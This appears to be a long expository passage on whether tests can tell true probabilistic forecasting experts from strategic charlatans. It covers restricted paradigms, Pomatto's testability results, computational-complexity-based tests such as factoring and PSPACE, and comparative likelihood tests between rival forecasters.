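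She has no such assurance if no computer can calculate the true probabilities. Suppose the weather is fixed in advance, but no computable rule can distinguish it from tosses of a fair coin. Bob can then pass by forecasting 0.5 every day, even though each day's true probability is 0 or 1.

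## Tests that work when the possible theories are restricted

The impossibility theorems assume that Alice promises to accept a true expert whatever law governs the data. She can make a weaker promise by naming a set of laws in advance, assuming that the true one is among them, and rejecting any theory outside the set. Economists call such a set a *paradigm*. Pomatto points out that most empirical studies already assume a specific model and leave only a few parameters unknown. A paradigm can express what people know about a problem, what a scientific theory implies, or what a forecast must look like to be useful.

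Restricting the theories Bob can submit can take away his best strategies. In a ten-day test that allows any theory, he can nearly always beat a benchmark law by submitting a theory that rules out one randomly chosen history. If the first nine outcomes match that history, his theory makes the tenth certain. Bob can't submit this theory if Alice accepts only those in which the outcomes are independent tosses of one coin, because earlier tosses don't affect later ones. He then needs another strategy.

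### Guessing the bias of a coin

Under this restriction a theory is a single number q, the coin's bias, which is the chance of a 1 on each toss. Alice can build a benchmark by averaging over all the coins, with equal weight on every bias from 0 to 1. The average gives a particular history with k ones in n tosses the probability

∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)],

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and C(n, k) is the number of histories with k ones. The benchmark therefore makes every number of ones from 0 to n equally likely. Bob passes if his coin gave the observed history a higher probability than the benchmark did, which means that

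C(n, k) × qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 1/(n + 1).

Suppose the true bias is 0.7. An expert who said 0.7 passes if 100 tosses give between 61 and 79 ones, which happens 96% of the time. An ignorant Bob might pick his forecast uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If 70 ones come up, he passes only if he picked a number between about 0.60 and 0.79, so his chance of passing is 19%.

| Tosses | Expert passes | Bob passes with a uniform guess | Upper limit on what any lottery can guarantee |
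|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 7% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 3% | 3% |

The last column covers every lottery Bob could devise. Suppose someone picked the coin at random, with all biases equally likely. After 100 tosses, every number of ones from 0 to 100 would be equally likely, and any bias Bob could announce passes on at most 21 of those 101 numbers (a bias of 0.5 passes on 40 to 60). His chance of passing, averaged over all coins, is therefore at most 21%, so there is some coin on which his chance is no higher than that. Alice needs about 3,000 tosses to lower this limit to 5%.

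### Which paradigms Alice can test

Pomatto calls a paradigm *testable* if, for every ε > 0, Alice can find a test that meets three conditions. If the true law is in the paradigm, an expert who reports it passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Whatever lottery Bob uses, he passes with probability at most ε under some law in the paradigm. Alice reaches a verdict after a finite number of days, and she can state that number as soon as she has heard the theory.

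His criterion uses the *total-variation distance* between two laws, which is the largest disagreement they have about any event:

‖P − Q‖ = the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E.

The distance between a fair coin and a coin of bias 0.7 is 0.2 on one toss. On ten tosses, their probabilities differ most for getting at least seven ones, which has a probability of 17% with the fair coin and 65% with the other, so the distance is 0.48. On 100 tosses it is 0.96, and on an infinite sequence it is 1, the maximum, because the two coins are certain to produce different long-run frequencies.

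Pomatto proved that a paradigm is testable exactly when Alice can choose a mixture of its laws, or a limit of such mixtures, whose distance from every law in the paradigm is as close to 1 as she likes. Such a mixture gives the predictions of a Bayesian who knows only the paradigm and has spread his beliefs over it. The coins meet this condition because each coin produces its own long-run frequency with probability 1, while the uniform mixture gives any exact frequency probability 0.

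A distant mixture Q is enough because Alice can pass Bob if his theory P gave the data a higher probability than Q did. The histories on which he passes form the event whose probabilities under P and Q differ most by the day of the verdict. If Alice waits long enough, the difference exceeds 1 − ε, so the event has a probability above 1 − ε under P and below ε under Q. A true expert therefore passes with probability above 1 − ε. If the data came from Q, Bob would pass with probability below ε whatever theory he announced, even if he picked it by lottery. Q is an average of laws in the paradigm, so Bob's passing rate under Q is the average of his rates under those laws, and under at least one of them it is also below ε.

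For the converse, if Alice has a good test, the minimax theorem gives a single mixture Q under which every theory passes with probability at most ε. Each theory P passes with probability at least 1 − ε when it is true. So the probabilities that P and Q assign to P passing differ by at least 1 − 2ε, and Alice can make ε as small as she likes.

A paradigm needs many distinguishable laws to be testable. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two theories, which pass on different sets of histories. Bob can get a 50% chance of passing by tossing a coin to choose between them, but he can't guarantee much more than that. In Pomatto's terms, any mixture of two laws is within a distance of 1/2 of one of them. With ten laws that can be told apart using the data, Bob's guess would succeed only a tenth of the time.

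Pomatto turns this into an index, the greatest distance that a mixture can keep from the nearest law in the paradigm. If the index is 0, Bob can manipulate every finite test that accepts true experts. If it is 1, the paradigm is testable. There are also cases in between. Suppose Alice assumes only that the chance of rain on the first day is below 25% or above 75%. This set of laws isn't *convex*, meaning that it leaves out some averages of its own members, such as an average that gives a 50% chance. But moving the first day's chance by about 25 percentage points turns any mixture into a permitted law, so the index is only 0.25 and the paradigm isn't testable. (Contracts that pay money follow a different rule, for which Moshe Babaioff and co-authors showed in 2011 that non-convexity is enough.)

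### The best test for a given amount of data

Alice may wonder whether a cleverer test would catch Bob sooner. Suppose she has decided how many days of data to collect for each theory and how often she must accept a true expert, for instance 95% of the time. Pomatto proved that no test within these limits leaves an ignorant Bob with a lower guaranteed chance of passing than a suitable likelihood-ratio test. That test accepts a theory P if

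P(data) > λ × Q(data)

and rejects it if the inequality goes the other way, with a random verdict in case of a tie. Alice has to choose the mixture Q carefully, and the threshold λ can differ from theory to theory.

The result extends a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved for ordinary statistical tests. In their setting, a statistician must choose between two fixed hypotheses while limiting the risk of rejecting the first when it is true. She minimizes the risk of accepting it when the second is true by comparing the probabilities of the data under the two hypotheses. In Alice's case, Bob's theory is the first hypothesis and the mixture is the second. But Bob may choose his theory strategically, and Alice can choose a mixture she doesn't believe. Pomatto picks the mixture that makes the best theory Bob could announce do as badly as possible, then applies the lemma to each theory.

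The theorem also covers paradigms that aren't testable. The best test for them is still a likelihood-ratio test, but it may not be good enough to keep Bob away.

If one deadline applies to all theories, Alice doesn't need Bob's whole theory. She can calculate the probability he gave to the observed history by multiplying the probabilities he gave each day to what occurred. If she can test a paradigm by a common deadline, she can test it from daily forecasts alone, with error rates at most twice as large. She also has to check that his forecasts fit the paradigm, which for a coin means that he must give the same forecast every day.

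### Testable and untestable paradigms

The coin model is too simple for weather, because wet days often follow wet days. In a *Markov* law, tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather. Such a law has two main numbers, the chance of rain after a wet day and the chance after a dry one. Alice can make her benchmark by drawing both uniformly at random. Under any given Markov law, the share of wet days followed by another wet day settles at one value (unless it eventually stops raining). The benchmark gives that value probability zero, so the paradigm is testable.

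Pomatto also shows that the much larger class of *mixing* laws is testable. A law is mixing if every finite history is possible and knowing the history makes almost no difference to the probabilities of events far enough in the future. Alice can use an equal mixture of 100 coins with different biases as her benchmark. She divides all infinite sequences into 100 groups by their long-run frequency, one for each coin, and puts any sequence that matches none of the coins into the last group. Changing finitely many outcomes never moves a sequence to another group, and a mixing law must give any event with this property a probability of 0 or 1. So each mixing law puts all its probability on one group, while the benchmark gives each group 1%. The distance between the law and the benchmark is therefore at least 0.99, even for laws that look nothing like a coin.

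But Alice can't set one deadline for all mixing laws. A law can follow almost any pattern for the first 1,000 days, then become a series of coin tosses, and still be mixing. The paradigm therefore hardly restricts Bob up to day 1,000, and he can use a lottery like the one in Sandroni's theorem. The test works only because the date of the verdict depends on the theory, and for some theories Alice must wait a very long time.

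Economic theory can supply a paradigm too. In a 2019 version of his paper, Pomatto considers an investor whose type Alice doesn't know. She assumes that he invested because he expected to gain, so she accepts only theories of future prices under which the investment pays on average for at least one type. If there is only one type, the paradigm is generally untestable, because he also gains on average under any mixture of theories under which he gains on average. If there are many types, each of whom could gain when all the others lose heavily, a mixture of accepted theories can make the investment a losing one for every type, which puts the mixture outside the paradigm. If there are enough types and the possible losses are large enough, Alice can test Bob as accurately as she likes.

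A paradigm can be untestable because its laws are too similar. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent model people who distrust their own best guess P and consider all laws near it. They measure nearness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which for another law P′ is the average of log(P′(data)/P(data)) when P′ is true. Pomatto shows that a paradigm isn't testable if it contains P and all its laws have a divergence from P of at most some fixed α. Their total-variation distance from P is then at most √(1 − e^(−α)), which is about 0.31 for α = 0.1. Bob can announce P whichever law is true. If Alice's test accepts P 95% of the time when P is true, it must accept P at least 64% of the time under every other law in the paradigm. More data won't help her, because the limit applies to the whole sequence. If P is a fair coin, a coin with a bias of 0.51 would not belong to this paradigm,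 because its divergence from P exceeds 0.1 after about 500 tosses.

### Why a smaller paradigm can be harder to test

Alice's test can stop working if she rules out too many laws. For every lottery Bob might use, she needs a law in the paradigm that defeats it, and a smaller paradigm may not contain one. In the extreme case, the paradigm has only one law, and Bob can announce it without knowing anything else.

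Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999) introduced a more interesting class of laws in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*. One can describe a random process as a mixture of other processes in infinitely many ways. They looked for a description whose components are *learnable*, so that someone who watches the data can find out which component is at work, and *sufficient for prediction*, so that past data don't improve predictions once the component is known. For example, someone might draw a coin from a bag of differently biased coins and toss it forever. An observer can learn the bias from the tosses, and once the observer knows the bias, past tosses don't help predict future ones.

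Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations*, designed a test for this class. The expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and Alice checks that prediction. A true expert passes, and an ignorant forecaster like Bob can't manipulate the test. Suppose the weather is dry for 1,000 days and wet from then on. Pomatto notes that the class contains deterministic laws like this one. An expert who knows the law can name a date after the change, but Bob doesn't know when a change will come, and it may come after any date he names.

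The Israeli university Technion (2007) listed *exchangeable* laws as a special case when it announced a talk on this work. A law is exchangeable if any two histories of the same length with the same number of wet days are equally likely, whatever order the wet days come in. Bruno de Finetti proved that every such law is equivalent to drawing a coin from some bag and tossing it forever. If Alice narrows the paradigm to these laws, Bob can pass the test with the date. He names day 10,000, by which time the share of wet days will typically be within half a percentage point of the coin's bias, and predicts that the share will stay the same. Alice's restriction rules out the laws under which the weather changes after his date.

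No other finite test would help Alice here. A mixture of bags is another bag, so any benchmark she could build is itself a permitted law, and Pomatto's index is 0. This paradigm, the class of exchangeable laws, becomes testable if she either narrows it to single coins of known bias or widens it to the class of learnable and predictive laws.

Sandroni and Shmaya found that Alice can test exchangeable laws if she has infinitely many outcomes and daily forecasts. She can work out exactly which coin was drawn from the long-run frequency, and what Bob believed about the bag from his forecasts along the way. Suppose the first outcomes are all 1s and he forecasts 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The running products of these forecasts are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which must be the averages of q, q² and q³ over the coins in his bag, where q is a coin's probability of giving a 1. If she continues forever, she gets the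 average of every power of q, and these averages determine the bag completely. The forecasts also determine the bag on any other sequence of outcomes.

Bob then announces a probability law for a single number, which Alice sees exactly. She can apply a version of the global category test to it. A true expert passes with probability one, and any lottery fails with probability one on a topologically large set of exchangeable laws. With a finite record, she could estimate the frequency as precisely as she liked, but Bob could still manipulate any finite test. Infinite data wouldn't be enough without the restriction to exchangeable laws, because by Shmaya's theorem Bob can manipulate tests of daily forecasts when every law is possible.

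### A tester with her own beliefs

Pomatto's Alice uses a mixture because it makes a good test, whether or not it matches her beliefs. In Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian testing* (2011), she has a prior probability over the possible laws that represents her real beliefs. She compares Bob's probability for the data with her own, updating her forecasts as the data arrive. Under her prior, an ignorant Bob fails with probability one, so she expects to catch him even if he is willing to take a test he might fail.

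An expert needs a lasting advantage over Alice to pass. In Pomatto's account of the condition, the sum of the squared daily differences between her forecasts and the expert's must grow without limit. Suppose Alice is sure that a coin has a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7 and thinks both equally likely. She will soon work out which it is, and an expert who knows the bias can never give the data more than twice the probability she does, because half her prior was on the right coin. If she thinks all biases are equally likely, she learns more slowly. The expert's probability is then about 9 times hers after 100 tosses with 70 ones, and about 87 times hers after 10,000 tosses with 7,000 ones. The ratio has no upper limit.

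The test therefore fails experts who know a law that Alice can quickly learn herself, as Stewart (2009) states explicitly in the working-paper version of *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*. Stewart shows that the set of such laws is topologically small. These laws may still be likely in practice, but Alice loses little by rejecting an expert whose forecasts she could soon match.

### What a restriction costs Alice

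The same difficulty arises with any paradigm as simple as the coin model. After 100 tosses, Alice's own estimate of the bias is typically off by 4 or 5 percentage points, so an expert could still tell her something useful, but a guesser has a 19% chance of passing the test. After 10,000 tosses the test is reliable, but Alice can then estimate the bias to within about half a percentage point by counting the ones, so she hardly needs Bob.

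A paradigm can also exclude the true theory. Suppose it rains with probability 90% after a wet day and 10% after a dry one, and Alice accepts only coin theories. An expert who reports this law fails at once because it is not a coin theory. If he hides what he knows and announces a fair coin, which has the right long-run frequency, he still fails about half the time after 100 days, because wet and dry spells make the number of wet days vary far more than it would with a fair coin.

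Alice can reduce this risk with a larger paradigm. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one that excludes only theories whose forecasts are too often close to 50%. It requires the average of (forecast − 0.5)² over the first m days to exceed some small number, whatever the outcomes. Alice chooses a number K and passes Bob if his theory makes the data at least K times as likely as a fair coin would. If m is large enough, this test accepts true experts and stops an uninformed Bob by day m. Alice could not infer the true law from the data here, so an expert would be useful to her. Pomatto shows that Alice can pick any law and, for a given ε, admit every law whose distance from it exceeds 1 − ε. She can then test Bob with error rates of at most ε, but no larger paradigm containing all these laws is testable.

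But if she picks the fair-coin law, she has to reject an expert who knows that the outcomes are fair coin tosses. He may be the one worth listening to in a field where many people claim to see patterns, such as the daily direction of share prices.

Large paradigms also make it easier for Bob to ignore the risk of failing. Pomatto points out in the 2019 version that the test deters Bob only if he judges his chances by the worst law in the paradigm, which is a more pessimistic assumption when the paradigm is larger. In Olszewski and Sandroni's proof, the law under which he fails produces one particular sequence with certainty, and he may not consider that law a realistic possibility.

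The coin test doesn't require Bob to be so pessimistic. Suppose he has a hunch that the bias is between 0.65 and 0.75, and draws his theory from that range. If the true bias is 0.7, he passes about 27% of the time after 10,000 tosses and about 3% after a million. Pomatto shows that under the uniform benchmark, with enough tosses, every lottery is likely to fail on some coin near any bias Bob has in mind, so even a fairly accurate hunch doesn't make the test safe for him.

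## How much computation it takes to fake expertise

If Alice restricts the paradigm, she no longer promises to accept a true expert under every law. She can keep that promise if she instead assumes that Bob's computing power is limited. The impossibility proofs show only that some lottery passes her test, and finding it may take far more computation than Bob can manage.

Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, turned this idea into theorems. They treat Bob as a computer program and measure his complexity by how his running time grows with n, the number of outcomes so far. A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Computer scientists usually consider such programs practical. A program that needs 2ⁿ steps is impractical because, at a billion steps per second, it would take about 40 trillion years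 to handle 100 outcomes.

Their tests all have a deadline and use only Bob's daily forecasts, so Sandroni's theorem implies that a Bob with unlimited computing power can pass them.

### Simulating the forecaster

Suppose first that Bob doesn't randomise and that Alice knows his program. She runs it herself and builds a sequence s* by choosing, for each day, the outcome that the program makes less likely. For example, Bob's program might add one to the number of wet days so far and divide by the number of days plus two. Alice's sequence is then dry, wet, dry, wet, dry (if she settles ties with a dry day). Bob's forecasts of rain along it are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, so he gives the whole sequence a probability of

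1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60.

Alice fails a forecaster only if s* occurs and his forecasts gave it a probability below 5%. As with Alice's 1,024 tests for ten-day sequences, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes this test with probability at least 95%. But Bob is certain to fail if the weather follows s*.

Alice can catch every program with a given running time t(n) by using a longer sequence. She numbers the programs and takes them in the order 1; 1, 2; 1, 2, 3; 1, 2, 3, 4; and so on. Each day she chooses the outcome to which that day's program gives the lower probability. Every program gets infinitely many days, and after five of them its probability for the sequence is at most 1/32, or about 3%. Program 1 has had five days by day 11, and program 100 by day 5,456. This method is a form of *diagonalisation*, which Georg Cantor used to show that no list can contain every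 infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. He built a sequence that differs from the first entry in the first place, from the second in the second, and so on.

If the weather follows Alice's sequence, every program with running time t(n) fails once the test is long enough. If the programs randomise, she chooses the outcome that the day's program is more likely to underrate. Her running time is t(n) times a polynomial, because she has to run many programs. She must also be able to calculate t(n) to stop any program that exceeds it.

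Fortnow and Vohra call this result unsurprising. It protects Alice only while she has more computing time than Bob. If he has enough time to compute s* himself, he can forecast its next outcome with certainty for as long as the weather follows it. He then gives s* a probability of 1, and he passes automatically if the weather departs from it.

### A test that requires factoring

Alice can also set a test that takes her little computation but would take Bob a great deal. In Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test, she reads the outcomes as a whole number followed by a list of numbers. She fails Bob if the list is the correct prime factorisation of the first number and his forecasts gave that list a probability below ε once the first number was known. Otherwise she passes him.

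In a small version, the first eight days encode a number in binary and the next eight encode two primes, the larger first. For example, 91 is 01011011, and its factors 13 and 7 are 1101 and 0111. If these sixteen digits occur, the verdict depends on the probabilities Bob gave to the last eight. With ε = 5%, the results are as follows.

| Probability given to each correct digit | Probability of all eight | Verdict |
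|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | Fail |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | Fail |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | Pass |
| 0.9 | 43% | Pass |

The test passes the truth because each number has only one correct factorisation. (The full version also lists how often each prime occurs and puts the primes in descending order.) Let pₘ be the probability under the true law that the first number is m, and let qₘ be the probability that its correct factors follow. A true expert can fail on m only if qₘ is below ε, and then only if the correct factors do follow. His total chance of failing is therefore

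Σ pₘqₘ < ε × Σ pₘ ≤ ε,

where the sums run over the numbers m for which pₘ is positive and qₘ is below ε. If there are no such numbers, he can't fail at all.

Suppose Bob can pass whatever the outcomes are. Anyone can then use him to factor 91. They tell him that the first eight outcomes were 01011011 and ask for his next forecast. They draw a digit at random with the probability he gives, tell him it was the outcome, and ask for another forecast. After eight draws they have two numbers. Since Bob would pass if 13 and 7 occurred, he must give those eight digits a probability of at least 5%, so the draws produce the right factors at least 5% of the time. Each attempt is easy to check by multiplying, and the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is more than 99%. If Bob randomises his forecasts, the same method works with a slightly lower chance per attempt.

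Small numbers such as 91 are easy to factor by hand, but nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits. Much commercial cryptography relies on this difficulty. Alice only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime, and both tasks take polynomial time. If the outcomes include enough meaningless extra digits, her running time is proportional to the length of the record.

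### A test that requires even more power

Factoring may turn out to be easier than people think, so Fortnow and Vohra also built a test based on a harder class of problems. *PSPACE* is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A computer can reuse the same memory as it explores the possible continuations one at a time, but there are a vast number of them. The hardest problems in the class are *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

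The factors of a number are a short proof that anyone can check. Nobody knows of an equally short proof that a player can force a win, because such a proof would have to cover every possible reply by the opponent. But Alice can check such a claim by questioning someone with unlimited computing power. In this *interactive proof*, a prover tries to convince a verifier, who asks random questions. Building on work by Fortnow and three co-authors, Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE.

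In each round of Shamir's method, the prover sends a polynomial and the verifier replies with a number drawn at random from a set of q numbers. A prover who defends a false claim has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree m can agree at no more than m points, so each round has at most m bad numbers that could hide the error. If the verifier draws none of them, a false claim always fails, and only one series of messages convinces the verifier of a true claim.

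In Fortnow and Vohra's test, the outcomes encode a claim and a complete exchange between prover and verifier. If n is the length of the claim, Alice fails Bob if all of the following hold:

1. The exchange would convince the verifier.
2. Bob gave each of the verifier's numbers a probability of at most 1/√q.
3. He gave the prover's messages a combined probability of at most 1/n.

The condition on the verifier's numbers protects the true expert. If bad numbers were likely under the true law, many messages could convince the verifier, and an expert might correctly give each of them a low probability and still fail. But if he gives no number a probability above 1/√q, the chance of a bad number in any of r rounds is at most mr/√q, where m is the degree of the polynomials. For a q of about 2¹⁰⁰, with 100 rounds and polynomials of degree 10, this is less than one in a trillion. If there are no bad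 numbers, he fails only if the one convincing series of messages occurs although he gave it a probability of at most 1/n. For a claim of n = 1,000 digits, his total risk of failing is about 0.1%.

Suppose Nature picks a true claim, plays the prover correctly and draws the verifier's numbers evenly from the whole set. Bob can't give more than √q of them a probability above 1/√q, so he will almost never pass by the second condition. To pass, he must usually give the prover's messages a probability above 1/n. Anyone could then draw messages from his forecasts, as in the factoring example, and convince a real verifier about once in n attempts. For a false claim, even many attempts would almost always fail. Anyone could therefore use Bob's forecasts to answer any question in PSPACE.

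### Why calibration is so much cheaper to fake

In *Expressible inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) note that researchers have found polynomial-time methods for passing calibration tests. Hu and Shmaya also give a simple related test for which Bob needs only two running totals. Alice gives him a penalty point when his forecast is on the wrong side of one half and a credit point otherwise. After a starting date, she rejects him if his penalties exceed his credits by more than a set amount per day.

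Bob only forecasts 1/4 or 3/4, and he keeps a separate total of penalties minus credits for each forecast. He chooses between them at random, much as in the two-neighbour rule, but is more likely to pick the one with the smaller total.

Bob can do this because such a test adds up errors over many days, so later forecasts can make up for earlier ones. In the factoring test, he has to give enough probability to one particular sequence of outcomes, which he can find only by factoring.

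Calibration also gets harder if Alice has enough checking rules. Some lottery satisfies every rule a computer could carry out. But *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) shows that a program that calculates each day's odds from past outcomes alone cannot be calibrated under every computationally efficient rule that uses both outcomes and forecasts.

### Programs with no time limit

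Hu and Shmaya asked what happens if Bob may use any program, however slow. They call a test *expressible* if a program can determine from any finite record whether Bob has failed. They compare a test to a contract, which needs a definite procedure for deciding whether someone has broken it. All the calibration tests in the literature are expressible.

They proved that for every ε > 0 there is an expressible test that passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, yet every forecasting program fails it with probability above 1 − ε under some law. This law can be chosen so that a program can calculate it. For simplicity they require all forecasts to be fractions, but this isn't essential.

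Their test sets a separate trap for each program. With ε = 5%, the trap for program 0 is a sequence of 11 days. There are 2,048 such sequences, so at least one gets a probability of 1/2,048 or less from the program, averaged over its random choices. Alice picks such a sequence and, if it occurs, fails anyone who gave it less than 2.5%. Program 0 gives it 2.5% or more in at most about 2% of runs. Each later trap is one day longer and has half the threshold, so the trap for program 1 has 12 days and a threshold of 1.25%. A true expert's total risk of failing is therefore at most 2.5% + 1.25% + … = 5%.

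Some programs on the list never finish calculating a forecast. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the calculation will finish. Alice avoids this *halting problem* by working on all the traps in turn, a few steps at a time. If the weather has already followed a trap by the time she finishes calculating it, she rejects Bob then.

She can't set a deadline for this test. If she did, Bob could write a program that searches a finite grid of forecasting rules for one that is safe up to the deadline on every sequence. Sandroni's theorem guarantees that the search succeeds if the grid is fine enough.

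Without a deadline, Bob has to choose a plan for the first day that he can extend safely forever. At any point he can check whether a plan has been safe so far, but he also has to know whether it will ever reach a dead end, which is like knowing whether a search will ever finish. Hu and Shmaya show that if Bob could solve the halting problem, he could manipulate every expressible test that passes the truth. They also show that if Alice had the same extra power, she could build a test that defeats every Bob limited to that power, but a Bob who could solve the halting problem for her more powerful machines would pass it.

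Chang and Lyuu (2010), in *Efficient testing of forecasts*, studied the case where Bob uses a lottery of his choice to pick one non-random program, which then makes all his forecasts. They proved that Sandroni's result requires a more powerful forecaster. Fortnow and Vohra's sequence suggests that this is because any lottery over a numbered list of programs puts nearly all its probability on finitely many of them, and a long enough sequence can repeatedly go against the forecasts of each one. If Bob knows the length of the test, he can choose a lottery that works for that length, but it may not work for a longer test.

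Chang and Lyuu also proved that Sandroni's result no longer applies if Bob doesn't know the length of the test in advance. This doesn't contradict the theorem that Bob can pass future-independent tests forever, because that theorem assumes a true expert's risk of ever being rejected is at most ε. If Alice only limits the risk separately for each possible length, she can use tests that would together reject many true experts.

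### When Nature has limited computing power too

Fortnow and Vohra limit what Bob can compute but allow any law of nature. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, limit Nature as well. They borrow two terms from interactive proofs. A *complete* test passes the truth, and a *sound* test passes an uninformed forecaster only with low probability.

Their main theorem is that if a polynomial-time algorithm implements Nature, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every complete polynomial-time test with high probability. They found both positive and negative results for other definitions of completeness and soundness.

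This seems to conflict with an example in Fortnow and Vohra's paper. Suppose Nature picks two large primes p and q at random and outputs pq, followed by p and q. A computer can do this quickly, but any forecaster who passes the factoring test under this law can factor products of large primes on average. If factoring is hard, the theorem of Chung and colleagues can't cover this kind of Nature, but it can hold for one that calculates each day's odds from the outcomes so far. In the primes example, Nature has p and q before the outcomes reveal them, which makes the sequence easy to produce and hard to forecast.

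### When Bob can compute more than Alice

The factoring test can catch Bob only if the outcomes contain a correct factorisation. A rainfall record is very unlikely to contain one in the required format, so he could say 0.5 every day and pass. Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs need complicated laws of nature, but they give the example with random primes and suggest that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. In the abstract of the version published in *Econometrica* (2009), they claim only that an efficient forecaster can't always fool their test independently of nature. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because calibration is a practical test that Bob can fake with little computation.

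The hard tests can also reject someone who knows a great deal. In the example with random primes, a person might know exactly how Nature chooses the primes but not which ones it chose. Once pq has appeared, the true law gives its factors a probability of 1, but this person can't calculate them and will probably fail. A guarantee that the test accepts forecasts from the true law protects only an expert who can work out what those forecasts are. Hu and Shmaya explicitly assume that the expert can do this, although their results still hold if the test only has to accept experts whose forecasts a program could calculate.

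If Bob has more computing power than Alice, as an AI forecaster might, a test that has to simulate him within a deadline stops working. Hu and Shmaya's test has no deadline, so it can still catch a much faster Bob as long as he is a program, but Alice may have to wait a very long time. They show how to run it in polynomial time by limiting the calculation on day n to about √n steps for each record she examines. On that schedule, a rejection that takes a million steps to calculate can't come before day one trillion, almost three billion years after the start. Alice could do more steps each day, but some programs would still take longer to catch than she can wait.

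Alice doesn't need to compute more than Bob in the factoring and PSPACE tests because she only checks answers, but the problem must be too hard for him to solve. With a large enough quantum computer, Bob could factor quickly using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, so he would pass the factoring test without knowing anything about Nature. Computer scientists don't expect quantum computers to solve PSPACE-complete problems quickly, so he would probably still fail the PSPACE test if the outcomes contained the right kind of exchange.

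Alice could make sure hard sequences occur by choosing the primes herself and asking Bob to forecast their digits. But she would then learn only whether he can factor or has seen her primes, not whether he can forecast the weather.

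## Tests that compare rival forecasters

Alice has so far tested Bob alone, with a test he could study in advance. Suppose a second forecaster, Carol, predicts the same weather, and Alice's verdict on Bob also depends on Carol's forecasts. Bob can still study the test, but he and Carol announce their forecasts at the same moment each day, so he doesn't know what she will say. If she is a true expert, he may have no way to work it out.

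One step in the impossibility proofs fails when Carol also makes forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, point out that with a single forecaster Nature gains nothing by choosing among laws at random, because a lottery over laws is just another law. Suppose Nature tosses a fair coin every morning to decide whether that day's chance of rain is 80% or 20%. If Bob is the only forecaster, nobody can distinguish this weather from tosses of a fair coin, so he can say 50% every day and count as a true expert. Now suppose Carol learns each morning which chance Nature picked, and reports it. Bob's 50% is still right on average, but Alice can compare it with a better forecast. In Sandroni's proof, Bob answers any lottery by announcing its average law, which is no longer good enough when Carol knows which law Nature picked.

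A benchmark that Alice builds herself would not have the same effect unless she restricted the paradigm, because Bob would know how she built it.

### Comparing likelihoods

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, Alice multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened each day, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. It is easier to add logarithms. If Carol gave the outcome of day t the probability cₜ and Bob gave it bₜ, the running total is

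Λₙ = ln(c₁/b₁) + … + ln(cₙ/bₙ).

Alice picks Carol if the total is positive and Bob if it is negative. Here are ten days of weather with each morning's coin toss. Outcome 1 is rain.

| Day | Carol's forecast | Bob's forecast | Outcome | ln(cₜ/bₜ) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.47 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.02 |
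| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.47 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.47 | 1.43 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.92 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.47 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.47 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.47 | 1.93 |

Bob and Carol are both perfectly calibrated over these ten days. It rained on five of the ten days when Bob said 50%, on four of the five days when Carol said 80%, and on one of the five when she said 20%. But Carol gave these outcomes e^1.93, or about 6.9, times the probability that Bob did. Ten days are too few to judge safely between them, since Bob would be ahead about 12% of the time even if Carol's probabilities were correct. After 100 days, he would be ahead less than 0.1% of the time.

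Bob can avoid losing to Carol by making almost the same forecasts as she does, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that this is essentially the only way. Suppose Carol is a true expert. For any margin d and any error rate ε, there is a number K such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, either Alice picks Carol or Bob's forecasts were within d of Carol's on all but at most K days. K depends only on d and ε, not on the law behind the weather, Bob's strategy or the length of the test.

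Their proof uses a theorem that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 1992, but a simpler calculation gives a value for K. Let R be Bob's product divided by Carol's. On a day when Carol says p and Bob says q, the square root of R changes on average by a factor of

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)),

because Carol's probabilities are the true ones. This factor is 1 if the forecasts agree and at most √(1 − d²) if they differ by d or more. After K days of disagreement, the average of √R is therefore at most (1 − d²)^(K/2). Bob is ahead only if √R is above 1, and the probability of that can't exceed the average. Setting the bound equal to ε gives

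K = 2 ln(1/ε) / (−ln(1 − d²)).

For an error rate of 5%, K is about 600 if the margin is 10 percentage points and about 64 if it is 30 points. The same figures hold if Bob randomises or decides as he goes along when to disagree.

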